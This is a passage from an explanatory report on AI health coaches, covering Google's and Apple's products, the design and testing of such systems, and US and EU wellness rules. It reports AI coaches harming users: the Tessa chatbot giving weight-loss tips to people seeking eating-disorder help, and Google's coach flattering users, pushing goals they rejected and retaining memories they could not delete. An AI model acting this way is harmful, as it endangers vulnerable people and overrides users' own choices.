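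Walking speed is a health proxy, and trying to raise it here could easily have backfired. The dog slows the walks but is also the reason for two walks a day, so someone who left it at home might walk faster but less often. TechRadar suggests that Google tuned the coach too strongly toward fitness, but that doesn't explain another user's complaint that the coach recommended rest every day. The coach may give too much weight to the latest detail it received.

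The coach's memory has caused similar trouble. In *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, Bhatia (2026) describes once asking the coach whether it was fine to take two supplements together before bed. Almost every evening afterward, the coach asked whether he was keeping up the routine. Google says users can update their details by talking to the coach, but Bhatia found no list of what it had stored and no real way to delete anything. He began asking Google's general chatbot his casual health questions instead.

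All these complaints are anecdotes. Journalists collected many of them from Reddit, where annoyed users have more reason to post than satisfied ones. If a million people used the coach and it gave one in a thousand of them absurd advice, a thousand people would have something to complain about, so the number of complaints is weak evidence of how often the coach fails.

In TechRadar's *I've been using Google Health's new AI Coach for a week*, Evans called the coach the best health-focused AI assistant he had used, though he disliked its flattery. When he pasted in his notes from a gym session, it logged the exercises correctly and suggested a workout for other muscles. It also estimated the nutrients in meals from photographs. Its assessment of a short run took his recent illness into account, but at other times it irritated him by repeatedly mentioning his cold.

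Bhatia liked the short summaries and being able to ask about his own data. When he asked the coach to compare a month of sleep on days with and without exercise, it reported slightly better sleep on days without. The comparison is only observational, and the difference may be noise. If his sleep score typically varies by 8 points from night to night, and he exercised on 12 of 30 days, a gap of up to about 6 points could easily be due to chance. A user who skipped workouts to sleep better would be acting on very little evidence.

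TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* (2026) reports that an August update let users remove the coach's comments from the app's opening screen while keeping it available elsewhere. Users could already turn the coach off completely, and Persaud's November article, *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (2026), explains how. Stinson's *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (2026) reports that complaints continued. The trials of PEARL and Bloom tested different systems, so they can't show whether Google's coach gets people to exercise more.

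### Apple's Health Age

On September 9, 2026, Apple (2026) announced a readiness score for its new watches and a redesigned Health app with AI-written guidance. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign* describes summaries of recent sleep or a new peak in VO2 max. The app also calculates a "Health Age". iClarified's *Apple Unveils Redesigned Health App With Apple Intelligence, Watch Readiness Score* (2026) lists VO2 max, resting heart rate, sleep and heart rate variability among the inputs, and users can add lab results for HbA1c and LDL cholesterol.

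Health Age therefore relies partly on the same watch readings that contributed to Fowler's F. If average VO2 max falls by 4 points per decade of age, an estimate 6 points too low would make someone look 15 years older on that measure. Apple could remove the average error by comparing each user with other people who wear its watches, since their estimates run low too. That wouldn't remove the variation from person to person, which is also about 6 points. The other measurements in Health Age would reduce the effect of the error, by an amount that depends on how Apple weights them.

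MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Beta Previews New Apple Intelligence Health App* (2026) reports that developers began testing the redesigned Health app in September and that Apple planned to release it later in the year. Apple released iOS 27.2 in late October without the redesigned app, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27.2 is out without the Apple Health revamp* (2026).

### The Tessa chatbot

Advice based on accurate data can also do harm if it reaches the wrong person. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US nonprofit, took its chatbot Tessa offline after users reported that it gave weight-loss tips to people seeking help for eating disorders. The tips included cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weighing oneself weekly. Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten replies, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI.

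Many overweight people receive similar advice from their doctors, but it can encourage the illness in someone with an eating disorder. A coach that logs meals and weight could make the same mistake with a user who has an eating disorder but has never mentioned it.

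## Designing and testing an AI system that promotes health metrics

Anyone building an AI health coach has to decide which health metric to promote, what to reward the algorithm for, what to show users and how to test whether the coach works. Researchers have proposed answers to some of these questions and built them into systems such as Oralytics. Other answers are only inferences from trials of drugs, payments and trackers, and nobody has tested them as design rules.

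### Choosing the metric

Designers should prefer metrics that randomized trials have linked to health outcomes. The drug trials strongly support this rule, because extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol were backed by plausible biology and good observational evidence, yet drugs that improved them didn't improve patients' health. Systolic blood pressure and LDL cholesterol qualify. Step counts qualify in part, because a walking program helped older people stay mobile in the LIFE trial. Sleep scores, heart rate variability and health ages don't qualify yet.

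The best-supported metrics, LDL cholesterol and blood pressure, are hard to use in daily coaching because LDL requires a blood test, blood pressure requires a cuff, and neither changes much after one good day. A designer could coach people on steps every day and also check blood pressure every few months in users who started with high readings. If those users' steps rose for a year but their blood pressure fell no further than a control group's, the extra steps would probably be doing little to lower it. This proposal is an inference, and it would cost more than relying on the tracker alone.

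How a number changes also matters. Beta blockers, for example, lower heart rate without improving fitness. A coach should therefore recommend behavior, such as a walk, and track heart rate only as a result. Google researchers built this rule into a coaching system they described in 2026.

### A health age for coaching

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) call their score Coachable Health Age. (The lead author is Simon Lee, who did not lead the PEARL trial.) It combines daily steps, sleep, resting heart rate and weekly minutes of moderate or vigorous activity. The researchers took published estimates of how strongly each measure is associated with diseases such as diabetes and heart failure, and converted them into years:

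health age − actual age = 10 × Σ wᵢ × ln(HRᵢ)

HRᵢ is the risk at the person's value of measure i, relative to the risk at a reference value. For steps, the reference is 8,000 a day, and each additional 1,000 multiplies the risk by 0.88. The weights wᵢ run from 0.48 to 0.88 and reduce double counting, since active people tend to do well on several measures at once. The factor of 10 comes from assuming that risk rises by about 10 percent with each year of age.

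For someone who walks 6,000 steps a day, the step count adds 1.2 years to the health age. Each further 1,000 steps takes off 0.6 years, up to a cap of 9,000 steps. A gain of 210 steps, the size of PEARL's effect in its second month, would lower the health age by about seven weeks.

Activity minutes stop counting at 500 a week, and a person with ideal values on all four basic measures gets a score 3.3 years below their actual age. The optional measures can change the score by more than that. A software prediction that someone is insulin resistant adds 6.9 years, so a wrong prediction would more than cancel the benefit of ideal values on the four basic measures. VO2 max has no cap, and each 3.5 points changes the score by 1.3 years. The Pixel Watch's errors in VO2 max typically varied by about 6 points, which would change the score by 2.2 years.

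Lee and colleagues tested the basic score on 14,663 Fitbit users in a US research program, 1,402 of whom were later diagnosed with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease. After adjustment for age, sex and body mass index, each extra year of health age was associated with a 2 percent higher risk, compared with the roughly 10 percent the formula implies. Adjusting for body mass index may have removed some of the harm of inactivity from the result, and the published estimates cover partly different diseases, but a user who lowers their health age by a year may benefit much less than the formula implies.

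Health age also added little to the prediction of illness. A standard test measures how often, in pairs of people, a model assigns the higher risk to the one who falls ill first, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. A model using age, sex and body mass index scored 0.649, and adding health age raised this to 0.654. Health age correlated more strongly with an established heart-health score than a blood-based age did (0.51 versus 0.41), but two of that score's seven parts come from the same tracker data as health age.

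The researchers also followed the score in 1,464 Fitbit users for two years without trying to change it. Relative to actual age, the score fell by at least a year in 549 users and rose by at least a year in 511. A company that had sold these people coaching and counted only the improvements could have reported success with more than a third of them.

### How the coach picks a plan

A second model forecasts how a user's body will respond to a plan over 12 weeks. The researchers trained it on weekly data from about 97,000 Fitbit users. They warn that its forecasts reflect associations, because illness, medication or stress can change both behavior and physiology. Someone with flu walks less and has a faster pulse, for example, so the model may overestimate how much walking lowers the pulse.

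The software then ranks plans by

years off health age / (1 + effort)

To calculate a plan's effort, the software divides each change in steps, sleep and exercise by how much that behavior usually varies for the person, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose a woman's steps typically vary by 1,000. A plan that only adds 1,000 steps has an effort of 1. If its forecast is 0.6 years, it scores 0.3, which is the forecast divided by one plus the effort. A plan that only adds 3,000 steps has an effort of 9 and, with a forecast of 1.8 years, scores 0.18, so the software ranks the smaller change higher.

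With this penalty, if the benefit is proportional to the change, the score for a single behavior depends on x / (1 + x²), where x is the change divided by the person's usual variation. The score peaks at x = 1, so the highest-scoring plan is always a change equal to the usual variation, regardless of the benefit per step. This suits people with steady routines, but a warehouse worker whose steps vary by 4,000 between busy and quiet weeks would get a target of 4,000 more steps, unless another limit ruled it out, even though the job causes the variation.

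Lee and colleagues capped the step component at 9,000 but put no ceiling on step targets, because extra steps could still improve the forecast heart rate and activity minutes. As a result, the coach sometimes told people to walk even more when they were already very active but slept too little. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest adding ceilings.

Five lifestyle coaches compared plans written with and without the forecasts for 49 people, and preferred the version with forecasts in 71 percent of comparisons. Clinicians rated almost all the plans safe, but thought some forecasts, of a four- or five-year reduction in 12 weeks, were too optimistic. These forecasts make the coaches' preference hard to interpret, because an inflated forecast can also make a plan more persuasive. No users have followed the plans yet. Lee and colleagues note that tracker owners may be wealthier and more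 health-conscious than other people, and call for randomized trials to test whether the coaching changes habits or health.

### Setting the reward

Capping the reward keeps an algorithm from pushing people who already do enough. Oralytics caps the brushing time it rewards, and the Singapore trial paid for no more than 20,000 steps a day. The reasoning is sound, but neither trial compared a capped reward with an uncapped one. A cap does little harm if it is set where the benefit levels off, but with a lower cap the system stops encouraging people who could still gain.

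Data from real users give some support for penalizing messages, since HeartSteps suggestions had less effect the longer people were in an early study. But the evidence that a penalty improves results comes from simulations. Sending fewer messages also reduces early gains and gives the algorithm less data to learn from. A designer who doesn't know how large to make the penalty could set a simple limit, such as one message a day, and randomly assign some users a lower limit.

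The reward should also favor changes that last. This is an inference from the estimates for 200 extra steps a day, where the fading of the effect mattered much more than doubts about causation. Suppose one version of a coach adds 400 steps a day during a three-month program and 50 a day afterward, while another adds 250 a day during the program and 200 afterward. The first looks better when the program ends, but over the full year it averages about 138 extra steps a day, compared with about 213 for the second.

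An algorithm can't easily learn from such a delayed result. PEARL's algorithm received a reward for each day's message, up to 60 per person. If only the steps in the last week had counted, it would have received one reward per person, with little information about which messages had contributed to it. The designer could keep the daily reward and choose between versions of the coach by comparing how many steps people take after the messages stop.

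Users should be able to set and drop their own goals. The user whose coach advised leaving the dog at home had a good reason to walk slowly, which no sensor could detect. BE ACTIVE let participants choose a goal within a range but didn't test chosen goals against assigned ones, so the evidence that choice helps is weak. Some people will choose goals that are too easy, but that seems a smaller problem than a coach that keeps pushing a goal the user has rejected.

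### Limiting gaming

Insurers and employers should avoid paying for readings that people can easily fake or inflate. In Singapore, cash rewards looked more than three times as effective when measured by employees' own Fitbits as when measured by sealed monitors. Medicare's ACCESS model similarly excludes blood pressure readings that patients report themselves. Requiring readings that are harder to fake is less convenient because someone else has to take them, and people who live far from a clinic may lose the chance to earn a reward.

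If a program pays for tracker data, it can check the data against a second measure by giving a random sample of participants sealed monitors for a week. It should also record how long people wear their trackers. The Singapore results strongly support checking with a second measure. This check is also useful when no money is involved but a learning algorithm's reward depends on recorded steps.

### Limiting distress

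The experiments with false sleep scores give designers a reason to be careful with daily grades, but they didn't compare a grade with a range or a trend, so the case for showing uncertainty is an inference. A sleep app could show a weekly average next to the user's usual range and point out only changes that are unlikely to be chance. If a nightly score varies by 8 points, two weekly averages can differ by about 8 points by chance alone.

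The system should also give the same score each time it receives the same data, rather than an F the first time and a B the next. Lee and colleagues asked a language model to estimate people's health ages directly, and its estimates correlated with the heart-health score at only 0.11 to 0.21. A fixed formula can calculate the score consistently, though it may still be wrong, and the language model can explain the result.

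Ranges and trends may motivate people less than a single striking number. Lee and colleagues cite trials in which telling people their "heart age" or "fitness age" improved health behavior, including quitting smoking, although the results have been inconsistent.

An app should ask users about eating disorders before it starts counting their calories. The interviews with college women and the Tessa incident suggest why, but no trial has shown that screening within an app prevents harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are at high risk, and a short questionnaire identifies 80 of them but also flags 90 of the other 900. The app could hide calorie totals and weight targets from all 170. Letting users reverse that setting would make it less of a nuisance for the 90 flagged by mistake, but the 80 at high risk could then see the numbers again. A designer might reasonably require users to talk to a clinician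 before changing it.

Deciding whether to turn off irregular heartbeat alerts for users with health anxiety is harder, because an alert can reveal a real risk of stroke. Turning the feature off probably does more good than harm for a healthy 27-year-old who panics over normal recordings. Keeping the alerts on, with better explanations and fewer false alarms, may be safer for an anxious 75-year-old with high blood pressure.

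Every user should also be able to turn off scores, messages and stored memories separately. Google's coach now lets users hide its comments without losing access to the coach. Companies that offer these controls would collect less data and might have fewer subscribers, and the effect on anxiety is untested. But the controls are inexpensive to add, and users often know that a feature upsets them before anyone else does.

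### Testing the coach

Developers can test a learning algorithm on simulated users before real people depend on it. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience with HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis. They recommend building the simulation from earlier data, then varying how strongly people respond, how much they differ from one another and how much data is missing. After release, the software should log every decision so that staff can replay it, and should alert them when something fails. These steps can catch faults and badly chosen rewards, but they can't show that the system improves health, because the simulated users behave as the designers assume.

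To learn whether a feature works, the developer needs to keep a randomly chosen group without it. This is the best-supported rule. The Illinois wellness program appeared to save money until researchers compared randomized groups, and PEARL's 664-step gain shrank to 296 in the same kind of comparison. The control group should have the same tracker and ordinary app as the group with the feature. To learn whether the AI itself helps, the developer should send a third group messages chosen at random. The drawback is that some users must wait for a feature that might help them, as applicants in the ACCESS control group will for a year.

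Developers should analyze everyone in the group they were assigned to, which is difficult when people who stop wearing a tracker leave no data. Suppose a fifth of the coached users and a fifth of the controls stop, and the remaining coached users walk 200 more steps a day than the remaining controls. If coaching made no difference to those who stopped, the average gain across everyone assigned is 160 steps a day. If the coached users who stopped were walking 800 fewer steps a day than the controls who stopped, the average gain is zero. Developers could fill some of the gaps with step counts from phones, and could mail monitors to a sample of those who stopped.

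The trial should continue for several months after the messages stop, because in Singapore half of the cash group's gain over people without a tracker disappeared once the payments ended. The researchers should also set limits in advance for guardrail measures such as anxiety, injuries and disordered eating. Otherwise a company can decide afterward that a rise in anxiety was too small to matter. YourMove plans to measure anxiety and depression. Questionnaires take up participants' time, though, and people who feel worse may not answer them.

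### How many people a trial needs

Another form of the rule of thumb used for Bloom is

n = 16 × variance / difference²

where n is the number of people in each group. If daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,000, detecting a gain of 200 takes 16 × 2,000² / 200² = 1,600 people per group.

Suppose the developer instead wants to test whether the coach reduces the share of people who have a heart attack or stroke in a year from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p × (1 − p), which here is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The trial needs 16 × 0.0196 / 0.001², or about 314,000 people per group.

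| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 200 more | 1,600 |
| Daily steps, if only half of the group uses the coach | 100 more on average | 6,400 |
| Heart attack or stroke within a year | 2.0% to 1.9% | 314,000 |
| The same, in people at very high risk | 10.0% to 9.5% | 57,600 |
| The same, over ten years at the original yearly risks | 18.3% to 17.5% | 34,000 |

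At $100 per participant, the step trial would cost $320,000 and the one-year trial of heart attacks and strokes about $63 million. The step trial could also finish in a few months. Developers therefore have strong reasons to measure a proxy even when they would prefer to measure health.

The larger trial may still be too small. If 200 extra steps lowered heart attacks and strokes by only 1.7 percent, the reduction estimated earlier for deaths, a one-year trial would need about 2.7 million people per group.

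A trial can also need more people for its guardrail measures than for its main measure. If 5 percent of users would become much more anxious without the coach and 7 percent do with it, the trial needs about 2,300 people per group to detect the harm. An audit for inflated step counts can be much smaller. If the gap between a tracker and a sealed monitor varies by 2,000 steps from person to person, about 21 people per group would be enough to detect the 1,760-step discrepancy found in Singapore.

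Pooling a hundred trials with about 3,100 people in each group would match the one-year trial, provided they tested similar coaches and recorded the same illnesses. The pooled results could also show whether the coaches that add the most steps prevent the most illness, which is the kind of evidence that validates a surrogate. Long-term trials need fewer people because a larger share of participants fall ill during the trial, but the 34,000 in the table is enough only if the benefit lasts for ten years.

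A company with tens of millions of users could randomly assign 628,000 of them when it introduces a feature, but finding out who later becomes ill would be harder. Linking users' data to medical records is possible with consent. The program that supplied data for the health-age study has done this with Fitbit data for more than 22,000 people, though nobody assigned them to different kinds of coaching.

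### US rules for wellness products

US law exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle from device regulation, so a company can sell such a coach without running any of these trials. Physical products with the same purpose can still count as devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for them, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains.

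FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the current guidance, took effect on January 6, 2026, and is not legally binding. It covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. A company can claim that its product helps people sleep, exercise or manage their weight, but not that it treats obesity or an anxiety disorder. The company can mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that healthy habits help, and if it uses cautious wording such as "may help to reduce the risk of" type 2 diabetes.

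The guidance also lets wellness products use noninvasive sensors to estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and other measurements. A number that looks like a clinical reading needs validation, which can come from the manufacturer's own testing. The product may show ranges and trends and suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside the wellness range, but it cannot name a disease, call the reading abnormal or guide treatment. A glucose sensor with tiny needles doesn't qualify because it pierces the skin.

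One passage of the guidance excludes products that refer to specific diseases in their labeling or advertising. This is hard to reconcile with other passages, which allow cautious claims about diabetes and high blood pressure. Covington also warns that ambiguities may make the policy difficult to apply.

The fitness company Whoop shows how much can depend on presentation. In July 2025, the FDA warned it about a feature that estimates blood pressure from the wrist. According to MedTech Dive, the agency said at the time that blood pressure is inherently related to medical diagnosis. PhoneArena (2026) reports that Whoop later agreed to stop labeling readings as normal or elevated. The company called its changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. The FDA closed the case in June 2026 with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), that applies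 only to the modified feature.

Removing the labels may prevent false reassurance and needless alarm, but it makes the number harder to understand. Someone who doesn't know that 165 is high might ignore the reading. A coach could suggest seeing a doctor, but under the guidance it wouldn't count as a wellness product if it explained that the reading was abnormal.

The guidance contains little about distress. In one of its examples, software records food and alerts the user, a relative or a health provider to "unhealthy dietary activity". The FDA doesn't consider this software a device, and the example includes no screening for eating disorders. The rules are stricter for a coach that diagnoses or treats disease, and those for chatbots are still developing. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI and how to monitor them after release.

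### EU rules

In the EU, too, a coach's regulatory status depends mainly on what the manufacturer says it is for. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which is not legally binding, says that fitness apps are not medical device software, but that a smartwatch app that detects irregular heartbeats to find arrhythmias is. The maker of such a smartwatch app needs clinical evidence for its medical claims. Other EU and national laws can still apply to a fitness app.

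Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, not its risk of harm. An app intended to relieve the symptoms of anorexia therefore comes under the device rules, while a calorie counter sold for fitness may not, even if it worsens someone's anorexia.

A 2025 regulation on health data will require labels on wellness apps that claim to work with electronic health records. Manufacturers will issue the labels themselves, according to the text reproduced in Ringholm's *Labelling of wellness applications*. The rule does not apply yet, and Ringholm's *Wellness Application* notes that it will cover only companies that choose to meet the requirements for exchanging records. The label will certify that an app meets those requirements, so it isn't evidence that the app improves health.

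A coach sold as a medical device may also have to comply with the EU's AI Act. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The European Commission has separately proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026). The proposal aims to reduce uncertainty for companies and give patients faster access to safe devices, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).
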